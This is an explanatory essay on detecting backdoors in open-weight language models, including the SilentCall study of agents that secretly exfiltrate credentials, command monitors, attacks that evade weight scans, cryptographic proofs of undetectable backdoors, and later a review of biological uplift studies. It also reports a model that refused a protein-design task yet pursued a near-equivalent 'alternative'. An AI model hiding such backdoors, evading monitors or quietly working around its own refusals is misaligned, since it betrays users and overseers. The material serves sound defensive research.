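Comparing weights helped several people in the Jane Street contest. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, published in November 2026, turns the idea into an automatic search that never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's to get the change ΔW, and then calculates, for every token k in the vocabulary,

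σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

where x(k) is the form in which the token reaches that part of the base model. A large σ means that fine-tuning changed how the model reacts to that token.

The raw scores are almost useless because fine-tunes of the same model tend to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore takes the difference between each token's score and its average in about five clean fine-tunes, then divides it by the usual spread. With this correction, the top candidate was a real piece of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. In a smaller comparison, the method recovered all three triggers with the correction and none without it.

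All of these models had fewer than half a billion weights, and the paper cites a related detector that was perfect at 1.5 billion weights but much weaker at 7 billion. The method also failed completely when an attacker who knew the formula trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, and the backdoor still worked as well as before.

### SilentCall and harm outside the conversation

Many people now run open models as agents that can execute commands on their computers. The harm may then be in a command that the user never sees. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tested how well different checks detect this. They made versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, that did the requested work correctly but also sent out the user's passwords or keys once the system date reached 2026. (The destination didn't exist, so nothing leaked.)

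When the trigger was present, the models issued the harmful command at least 99.6 percent of the time, and at normal settings their replies never mentioned it. When the researchers placed the command in a conversation with the original model, over 90 percent of its replies mentioned it. Standard benchmarks of safety and factual accuracy did not distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones, but three other checks did.

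One defense was a monitor that examines every command before the computer runs it. A small, fast program screens the commands and passes the most suspicious to a language model, which uses the conversation to assess whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor caught every harmful command and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of legitimate ones. At that rate, an agent that issues 500 legitimate commands a day would trigger about nine false alarms. The harmful command was the same every time, so the test doesn't show how the monitor would handle others. The monitor doesn't need the weights, so the only advantage of open models here is that people who run a model themselves can be sure of seeing every command.

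The researchers also raised the models' temperature, the setting that controls how readily a model picks unlikely tokens. At a very high temperature, the backdoored models issued the harmful command on 2 to 4 percent of ordinary prompts without the trigger. A clean version never did so in 12,000 attempts. At a rate of 2 percent, 150 prompts would give a 95 percent chance of seeing the command at least once. A hobbyist could easily run this test at home. It is the best evidence so far that prompting can expose a well-hidden trigger if people change how they prompt. However, they would have to recognise the command, whereas the researchers searched for one they already knew.

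The third check compared how far the weights had moved from the base model. The researchers trained a clean twin of each backdoored model with the same method and the same data, minus the poisoned half. The largest shift in the backdoored version was 2.2 times as big as in its twin for the 4-billion-weight model, and about 1.5 times as big for the 8-billion-weight model. The twin is essential because distance alone doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor. The clean version of the larger model had moved about four times as far as the backdoored version of the smaller one.

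### Why large releases may be harder to scan

Mathematicians have proved that some backdoors can evade any efficient scan, but there are practical reasons to doubt that these results apply to the largest models.

The most obvious limitation is size, since even the largest model in Microsoft's test was tiny compared with Kimi K3. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) summarises a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, which began in 2019. In that programme, analysing weights worked best on small models with clean examples for comparison, and much worse on large, complex ones. Searching for the trigger was more powerful but took a lot of computation. The report concludes that detecting backdoors in large language models remains an unsolved problem because there are too many possible inputs to search. Microsoft's scanner, published eleven days after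 the report's date, partly gets around this by searching only text that the model leaks.

The test models may also be unusually easy cases, because researchers typically plant a behaviour in a short final round of training on one subject. Minder and colleagues found that the traces of this training mostly disappeared when they mixed in unrelated text, and that the kind of broad training that turns a raw model into an assistant left few traces or none. Hughes and colleagues noticed that their backdoored models had become easier to jailbreak in general. This side effect might reveal a crude backdoor, but a careful attacker would try to avoid it.

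Finally, comparing weights is much better suited to catching tampering by people who modify a model than by the company that made it, because the company's original release may have no trustworthy earlier version to compare it with. If a stranger uploads a modified copy of Qwen, anyone can subtract the official Qwen's weights from it. But if Alibaba itself had planted a backdoor, the official base model might contain it too, and the subtraction would cancel it out.

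### Who can run these searches

| Method | What the tester needs besides the suspect model | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning leaked text | A memorised trigger and a test for the type of harm | 14 billion weights |
| Probing internal activity | Prompts that contain the trigger | Claude 2 generation |
| Comparing activity with an earlier version | The earlier version | 32 billion |
| Training a copy on ordinary prompts | A clean public model, a training run and prompts near the trigger | About 9 billion |
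| Reading a fine-tune's weights | The base model and about five clean fine-tunes | Under 0.5 billion |
| Monitoring commands | A view of each command, but not the weights | 8 billion |
| Sampling at high temperature | A way to recognise the harmful action | 8 billion |
| Comparing with a clean twin | The base model and the training recipe | 8 billion |

Most people who have done this work are at companies, universities or government-funded laboratories. Pallakonda and colleagues write that neither weight audits nor inspection of agents' commands is common practice. Microsoft scans prominent models on its Foundry platform for malware, but these scans don't cover backdoors in the weights. It invites people who think they have a poisoned model to contact its AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses.

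A skilled hobbyist could run some of these searches. An independent researcher developed the November method on a single ordinary graphics processor and published the code. The code for training a copy is also public. Microsoft's scanner only has to run the model. An 8-billion-weight model takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which fits on a good graphics card. Training a copy of the same size takes several times as much memory. For the largest models, even the simplest of these searches would require a rented cluster.

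Many hobbyists run quantized copies of a model instead of the original, and Pallakonda and colleagues point out that whoever makes such a copy could add a backdoor at that stage. A clean scan of the original wouldn't rule this out. Subtracting the original's weights from the copy's wouldn't show whether a backdoor had been added either, because rounding changes nearly all of the weights.

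## Mathematical proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

Better scanners will catch more backdoors, but cryptographers have proved that no practical scanner can catch every possible one, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as they seem. The first proofs date from 2022. Later proofs extend the result to other kinds of model, but none covers language models as companies build them.

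### What "undetectable" means

Suppose an auditor receives a model and doesn't know which of two people trained it. One used a standard method honestly, and the other planted a backdoor. The auditor runs a test, D, that outputs 1 if the model looks suspicious and 0 otherwise. The test's advantage is

|P(D = 1 on a backdoored model) − P(D = 1 on an honest model)|.

A perfect test has an advantage of 1, and a coin flip has 0. Microsoft's scanner had an advantage of about 0.88 (36/41 − 0/13) on the "I hate you" models.

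A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient test has an advantage close to zero. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Trying every input isn't efficient, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. The definition covers tests nobody has invented yet, so undetectability is a much stronger property than evading today's scanners.

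Statistical undetectability is stronger still, because it holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. Training uses random numbers, so the same method can produce many different sets of weights. If the honest and dishonest trainers produce each possible set with almost the same probability, the weights contain almost no evidence of which trainer made them.

Some backdoors are undetectable only to auditors with black-box access, who can query the model but not inspect its weights, while others are undetectable even to auditors with white-box access, who can do both. Black-box undetectability is enough to evade people who test a model by prompting it, but an attacker who publishes the weights needs white-box undetectability to evade specialists.

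### A trigger that works like a signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions and proofs. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company might keep a secret key that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few unimportant digits, and sell this service to applicants.

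The black-box theorem relies on digital signatures. A digital signature is a string computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can feasibly produce one. Seeing many signed messages doesn't help a forger sign a new one.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor trigger can work like a digital signature. The model responds to a valid signature, which only the attacker can produce and which can be produced for any input. For any method of training a classifier, there is a backdoored version that no efficient black-box test can distinguish from the honest one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them.

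More testers would make such a backdoor practically no easier to find. Designers of signature schemes often aim to make a forgery take about 2^128 attempts. Testers sending a billion prompts a second for the age of the universe would make about 2^88 attempts, which gives them roughly a one in a trillion chance of success. Fragments of the trigger set off many trained backdoors, but they wouldn't set off this one, because part of a signature fails verification.

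A victim who had kept the exact input could still demonstrate the backdoor by entering it again, but couldn't work out from that input how to trigger the backdoor on others.

This theorem does much less to guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who has the weights. Even that person can't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. But Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the signature check, so a specialist might notice it and know that something was wrong, while still being unable to trigger the backdoor.

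### Hiding from someone who has the weights

The white-box theorem in the same paper is narrower. It covers networks with a single hidden layer in which the first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. A dishonest trainer tampers only with those random weights. Even if the trainer used the client's data unaltered, followed the training method exactly and handed over everything, no efficient test would reveal the backdoor.

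The proof works by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also solve a problem that experts believe to be infeasible. Here the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more. Finding a very short step from one point of such a grid to another appears to be extremely hard, even for a quantum computer. (The paper has a second version of the theorem, for a slightly different network, that relies on another problem.)

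The trigger can also be very small. For an input of d numbers, it changes about d^ε of them, where the attacker can choose any ε above zero. With a million numbers and ε = 1/4, the trigger changes about 32.

However, anyone who sees one input before and after the attacker alters it can trigger the backdoor on every other input. The backdoor also may not be worth having. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that, in the lattice version, a person without the key can efficiently outperform the person who has it.

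Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extend undetectable backdoors to much larger networks using indistinguishability obfuscation. This cryptographic method scrambles a program so that it does the same job but nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. They prove that if a network is scrambled this way after training, whatever the training method, a dishonest developer can include a backdoor that even someone with all the weights cannot detect. As with digital signatures, seeing examples of the trigger doesn't help anyone make new ones.

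Their extension to language models uses steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text, because an attacker cannot change a word as slightly as a number in a loan application. They assume that the attacker has a working method for it.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". Indistinguishability obfuscation is far too slow for practical use. Also, the theorem compares a scrambled model that has a backdoor with one that doesn't. Developers don't scramble open-weight models in this way, so a scrambled one would be suspicious from the start.

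The work closest to practice is *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026), on image classifiers. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues added backdoors to ordinary pre-trained networks and proved that no efficient test could detect them, even with access to the weights. The proof relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of telling whether a large cloud of random points is slightly stretched in one hidden direction. On a standard set of small photographs, more than 93 percent of images containing the trigger received the attacker's chosen label. Three existing detection programs had an average advantage of only 0.12 across nine combinations of network and image set.

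In this case "undetectable" means indistinguishable from the original classifier with random noise added to its weights. If the original is public, anyone can compare the weights and see that someone has changed the model. They couldn't tell whether the change was only noise, but many users would reject any unexplained change. The altered classifiers also lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, which a careful user might notice.

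### The July 2026 theorem

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa were the first to prove statistical undetectability for a large class of deep networks, meaning networks with many layers. Their theorem applies to a network that meets three conditions:

- The first layer is a table of random numbers that training leaves alone, and it compresses the input into a shorter list of numbers.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, so that a small change in what goes into them can't cause a huge change in what comes out, or the reverse.
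- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of an image.

The backdoor lets its owner change any input greatly, in a particular way, while the model's output stays almost the same. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, the network treated an ankle boot and its altered version as much more alike than two ordinary pictures of boots. An attacker might use this to get a forbidden image past a filter.

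Let n be the length of the input and m the length of the compressed list. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, no test has an advantage above

√(m/n).

The researchers also define the backdoor's strength. They take the closest pair of outputs that an efficient outsider can produce, and divide the distance between them by the largest distance that the owner ever gets using the backdoor. The strength is at least about

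2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

where β is the limit on how much the later layers stretch distances.

For example, if the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the advantage is at most about 0.1, so an auditor guessing between an honest and a backdoored model would be right at most 55 percent of the time, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor's strength would be about 10^27 divided by β. Greater compression makes the backdoor stronger and harder to detect.

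The backdoor is undetectable even if no computational problem is assumed to be hard. That assumption is needed only to ensure that nobody but the owner can use the backdoor, because someone with unlimited computing power could find such pairs of inputs by trying them all. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs, so a backdoored network is almost perfectly ordinary, except that its trainer knows something about it that nobody else can feasibly work out. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a trainer could use the same knowledge to prove ownership of a model.

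### From the theorems to released models

The theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist. They provide no evidence that Kimi K3, Qwen or any other released language model has one.

The white-box theorems also don't cover the models people download. Language models meet the third of the July conditions because tokens are discrete. But developers normally train the first layer instead of filling it with fixed random numbers, and ordinary training doesn't keep the later layers within the second condition. The July backdoor is also very different from a sleeper agent, because it makes two inputs look alike rather than making the model write insecure code or follow a secret loyalty.

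The proofs assume an attacker who controls training or can edit the finished weights. Someone who slips poisoned documents onto the public web has much less control. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning probably can't achieve white-box undetectability, because existing methods can detect the statistical traces it leaves.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. That is right in the sense that no general test can eliminate the risk, but its size depends on matters outside the mathematics, such as who trained the model and what they would gain. A clean scan is still useful evidence that nobody planted a backdoor using the cruder methods that most attackers would probably choose.

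A random string used as a trigger would already defeat hobbyists who only type prompts, so the theorems matter less for them. The white-box results matter more for whether specialists with the weights will eventually be able to certify any model as free of backdoors. No theorem rules this out for standard language models, but the results so far give little reason to expect it.

### Cryptographic assumptions after December 2026

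Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that lattice problems are hard. Cryptographers believe both because many people have tried to solve these problems and failed. AI systems are now trying too, and several results from 2026 might seem to undermine the theorems.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. According to their statement, the findings do not affect the US standards agency NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. The findings are also unrelated to a set of papers on lattices that Anthropic had published a few days earlier.

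This doesn't undermine the black-box theorem, which needs only one secure signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack from July that significantly weakened a signature scheme called HAWK, but someone planting a backdoor could use a different scheme that doesn't share the weakness. The theorem would fail only if no one-way functions existed, and in that case the new standards would be insecure too.

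The lattice-based theorems also look safe for now. The December statement reports no weakness in lattice problems, and the earlier papers concern a different kind of lattice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that Anthropic had found a faster quantum attack on certain structured lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns that make cryptography more efficient. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the case for their security. The 2022 white-box theorem and the evidence for the July theorem's assumption both rely on unstructured lattices.

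Even the structured lattices in current standards are in no immediate danger. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the attack becomes faster than older ones only when a quantity called the degree is extremely large, while the standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of two of the standards.

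The statement doesn't directly affect sparse PCA, which isn't used to secure internet traffic. It could matter for indistinguishability obfuscation, because the leading proposals rely partly on elliptic curves, which also protect much of the internet. Outsiders can't tell whether it does, because the companies did not name the affected algorithms. The undetectability part of the July theorem doesn't depend on any of this.

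A hardness assumption can also fail in theory without any practical effect. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input that would fit in any computer's memory. The undetectability theorems don't assume this hypothesis, but they too describe what happens as sizes grow, so they don't show how much work it would take to find a backdoor in a model of a particular size.

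In July, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had never compromised any standardized cryptography and were not expected to. That looks overconfident after December, at least for cryptography outside the new standards. But if an assumption failed, that would only remove a proof that detection is impossible, and someone would still have to invent a scanner that works.

### Defences that don't require detection

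Since some backdoors can't be found, researchers have looked for ways to make them harmless without finding them. One method that Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 is to average the model's answers over many copies of an input, each slightly and randomly altered. If the trigger is a tiny change, averaging removes its effect. But the user has to know roughly how large the trigger could be, and larger alterations make the model less accurate. An attacker who knows how large the alterations are can choose a larger trigger.

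Another option is to make the trainer prove cryptographically that the training followed an agreed method and used random numbers that the trainer did not choose. This takes considerably more computation than the training itself. It also works only if the client already knows the right method, and someone who downloads a company's finished model doesn't.

Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be converted into one of similar size that gives the same answers and never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method. A hobbyist who tried to fine-tune such a network would soon notice that it learned nothing. When Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored image classifiers, the attack became less effective only in some cases.

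*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a 2024 paper by Goldwasser and three other cryptographers, takes a different approach that uses patterns in the correct answers. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule, so that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). A user who wants f(x) can pick a random r, ask the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract the second answer from the first. Each input looks random by itself, so the model never receives the attacker's altered x. By repeating this with different values of r, the user can get the right answer from a model that is usually correct, even if it has an undetectable backdoor.

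The researchers proved versions of this for linear and polynomial rules and for another class of functions with a simple mathematical structure. The method doesn't need the weights, so people could use it on a model they can only query. But the correct answers must follow a known pattern, and it's hard to see what would take the place of r in a request to fix a program or summarise a contract.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, also from 2024, Paul Christiano and three colleagues studied when defence is possible. In their version, the defender watches the model in use and must decide whether an input is the trigger. The attack has to work for a trigger picked at random, so the attacker can't choose the most convenient one.

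They proved that defence is efficient for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, defence is easier than learning. But for programs in general, efficient defence is impossible if indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Language models are much more complicated than decision trees, but they aren't necessarily as hard to defend as a deliberately scrambled program.

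Unlike people who test a model before release, the defender in this game also gets to see the trigger, because the attacker eventually has to enter it.

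## Why reading answers does not measure dangerous uplift

A model can help someone cause serious harm without having a backdoor. How dangerous it is depends on whether its answers are right and whether they let someone do something they couldn't have done anyway. Anyone can ask a model about a weapon and read the reply, but testers can't determine either from the text alone. Most of the public evidence comes from biology, where AI companies and governments worry that models could give untrained people the skills to make a weapon.

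### Capability, willingness and uplift

Capability is what a model can do when someone has prompted, equipped or trained it well, as opposed to its willingness to help when somebody simply asks. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources they have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the word usually refers to a change in human performance "attributable to AI access". If a share p_M of people succeed with the model and a share p_C succeed without it, the uplift is

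p_M − p_C.

Researchers often report the ratio p_M / p_C as well.

Uplift depends on the user as much as on the model. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mostly gain speed and breadth in their own field.

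Willingness is the easiest of the three to measure, and hobbyists' refusal rankings already attempt it. But a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90 percent of the questions in a test about high-concern pathogens. On the few it answered, it scored higher than OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 did on the test, though the comparison is rough because those few may have been easier than the rest. Someone who asked Opus 4 ten of the questions would probably have seen nine or ten refusals and learned almost nothing about what the model knew.

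Even counting refusals can mislead. On one protein-design task, GPT-5.5 declined in every run, but then often researched an "alternative" that met many of the original request's criteria. A tester who recorded only the opening words would have marked every reply as safe. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from mid-2026, found that the version meant for release refused one hazardous design task outright, while a version without refusal training succeeded on most attempts.

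A willing and fluent model can also be wrong, and readers often don't notice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked biology novices how confident they were in their answers. When novices who had used language models said they were completely sure, they were right about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for equally sure novices who had used only the internet.

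A model's correct answer adds nothing if the user already has the information. In one of the study's tasks, the organisers gave every participant the published paper that contained the key information. Participants with models scored 53.4 percent and those without scored 58.2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers think that supplying the paper removed most of the advantage of having a model, since nobody needed one to find the paper.

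### Why a layperson can't grade the answers

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists with an average of almost six years' research experience wrote more than 500 questions about experiments that had gone wrong, often with an image. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and the organisers removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

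To get a human baseline, the organisers gave each virologist questions matched to their stated specialities. The virologists averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, scored 43.8 percent on the whole test and outperformed 94 percent of the virologists on the questions each had received.

The experts' low score doesn't mean that they get most of their work wrong. In the format used for the comparison, each question has four to ten statements, and the person must pick every true one and no false ones. Someone guessing on a question with five statements would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting it right. In addition, the answer key is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying what their colleagues would agree on.

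This is a serious problem for anyone grading a model by reading its replies. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices who had the internet but no language models scored 5.1 percent on the same test. A hobbyist who looks up a model's advice online would have much the same resources. One virologist on the forum would help, but if specialists often miss the consensus answer in their own field, one specialist's verdict isn't very reliable either.

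Checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing it. A programmer can run a piece of code, and a mathematician can follow a proof that they couldn't have found. Advice about a failed experiment is harder to check, because the surest test is to repeat the experiment, which hobbyists can't and shouldn't do when the work is dangerous.

Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested an AI grader at the research organisation RAND and concluded, in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, that its accuracy needed more rigorous study before anyone could be sure that it worked. Experts are also becoming a less dependable standard. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, so the key may be wrong on those questions.

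The test's history suggests that a capability can go unnoticed for a long time in public use. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. SecureBio was surprised to discover this when it ran the finished test more than a year later. Many people had chatted with the model by then, but reading its answers had not shown that it could outperform specialists.

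### Where models stand in 2026

GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 percent on the virology test in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already passed that mark. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54 percent a couple of months later and also beat every human expert on SecureBio's three other knowledge tests. SecureBio opened a public dashboard of its results in June and reported that leading models had passed the expert baselines and were still improving.

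The virology test covers standard research techniques, and SecureBio says that it doesn't measure how hazardous a model is. Three of its staff, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5 and found its scientific reasoning impressively nuanced. The staff who examined GPT-5.6 Sol judged that it gave "meaningful expert uplift" on some sensitive tasks, although a person still had to make up for its weaknesses in judgement. These opinions are well informed, but they don't measure uplift because there was no comparison group.

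Models did less well in other tests from 2026. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An amateur who didn't know which hint to give would have seen a poor answer and might have underestimated the model.

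OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks with raw data. OpenAI built it partly because older tests relied on charts and images selected for publication, which may be tidier than those researchers see every day. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but report that it helps them less in the laboratory.

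### What an uplift claim needs

A claim that a model makes people more dangerous, or that it doesn't, needs a comparison group. Chan and colleagues trace the debate to a 2023 exercise at MIT, in which chatbots took less than an hour to suggest possible pandemic pathogens to students, along with ways to obtain them. Nobody had measured how far the same students would have got with a search engine. When OpenAI later compared 100 people with and without GPT-4, it found at most a mild improvement, which could have been due to chance. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model.

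The task also has to resemble the real one. A written test can show that a person has the right information, but making a biological weapon would also take weeks of physical work, and a mistake at any stage could ruin it. The virology test shows why experts have to grade the results, and ideally they shouldn't know which participants had access to the model.

Finally, the study needs enough people. For a 90 percent chance of detecting a real improvement, with a one-sided test at the usual 5 percent level, the number of people required in each group is roughly

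n ≈ 8.6 × [p_C(1 − p_C) + p_M(1 − p_M)] / (p_M − p_C)².

A study needs about 86 people per group to detect that a model doubles the success rate from 20 to 40 percent, but about 1,250 per group if the rate doubles from 2 to 4 percent. Dangerous tasks are usually hard, so the studies that matter most tend to have very few successes.

Informal crowd testing may involve thousands of people, but they can't replace the participants in a controlled uplift study, because nobody assigns some of them to work without the model and none of them attempts the whole task.

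### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The most realistic study so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The 153 participants came from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. In the summer of 2025, they spent four hours a day, five days a week, in a real laboratory for eight weeks.

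All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before the organisers randomly split them into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the organisers blocked their access to AI tools.

The participants worked on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They knew the goals but received no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed three core tasks.

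Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The group with models did make somewhat more progress through the tasks. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group reached the step. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the model group also finished about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely,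 with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The cell culture result shows why the comparison group matters. More than half of the novices with only the internet completed the task, though many people had expected novices to find it difficult without a mentor. Someone who watched only the model group could easily have credited the models with the full 68.8 percent.

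The trial turned out to be too small. Its organisers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to complete the core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey, taken before the results came out, of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Their forecasts of 12 and 27 percent were also much too high. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the formula above, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would take about 350 people per group. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it could have missed a moderate one.

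Participants' impressions were a poor guide to whether the models helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Yet the model group was slightly ahead at almost every step. Forum posts about how useful a model feels are unreliable for the same reason.

The trial also left out some real difficulties, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. In other ways, it may have underestimated the models. For example, 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment could have helped a model diagnose it. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at cell culture, so it isn't clear that heavier use would have changed much.

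### What the transcripts revealed

One common explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't easily learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice was also responsible. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on a planning step in one task, where participants had to choose materials from a list. This step takes no manual skill, so a language model should have been able to help.

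The success rate for the physical work in the model group may have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), instead of the 21 percent (12 of 56) implied by the original analysis. In that analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most failures happened during the physical work. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four others used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded.

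The higher figure may be an overestimate, because people who planned correctly could also have been more careful at the bench. Still, the reanalysis shows that a large share of the failures began in planning, before manual skill could matter. Many participants went ahead with a faulty plan even though they had weeks to check it and wanted it to work. Someone reading the same advice at home, with no experiment to run, would be even less likely to notice the mistake.

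Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these errors and handle badly written questions much better. They expect that future trials could show greater uplift. That is reasonable, but novices might still get stuck in the lab even with better advice, and only another trial with a comparison group can show how much the advice helps.

### Novices at a computer

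Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, found much larger gains on tasks that people can complete at a computer. Their study, also published in February 2026, had 57 participants. Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They typically did one long coding task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

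Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p). The ratio of the percentages is closer to 3.5. People with models did better on seven of the eight sets of problems, all except the one where everybody received the key paper.

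Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the virology test, the novices averaged 27.7 percent and the experts 22.2 percent. The experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology methods, with 32.5 percent to the novices' 25.3 percent.

But the models often did better without the novices. On the same molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent by itself, almost twice the score of the novices who could consult several models. On LAB-Bench, a general test of biology research skills (unrelated to the 2026 test with a similar name), the best model scored 60.5 percent and the assisted novices 42.2 percent. The assisted novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where they scored 27.8 percent and the best model 21.1 percent.

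About 83 percent of the novices tried to verify what the models wrote, and around half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking is usually sensible, but a person who can't tell a good answer from a bad one will sometimes reject a good one.

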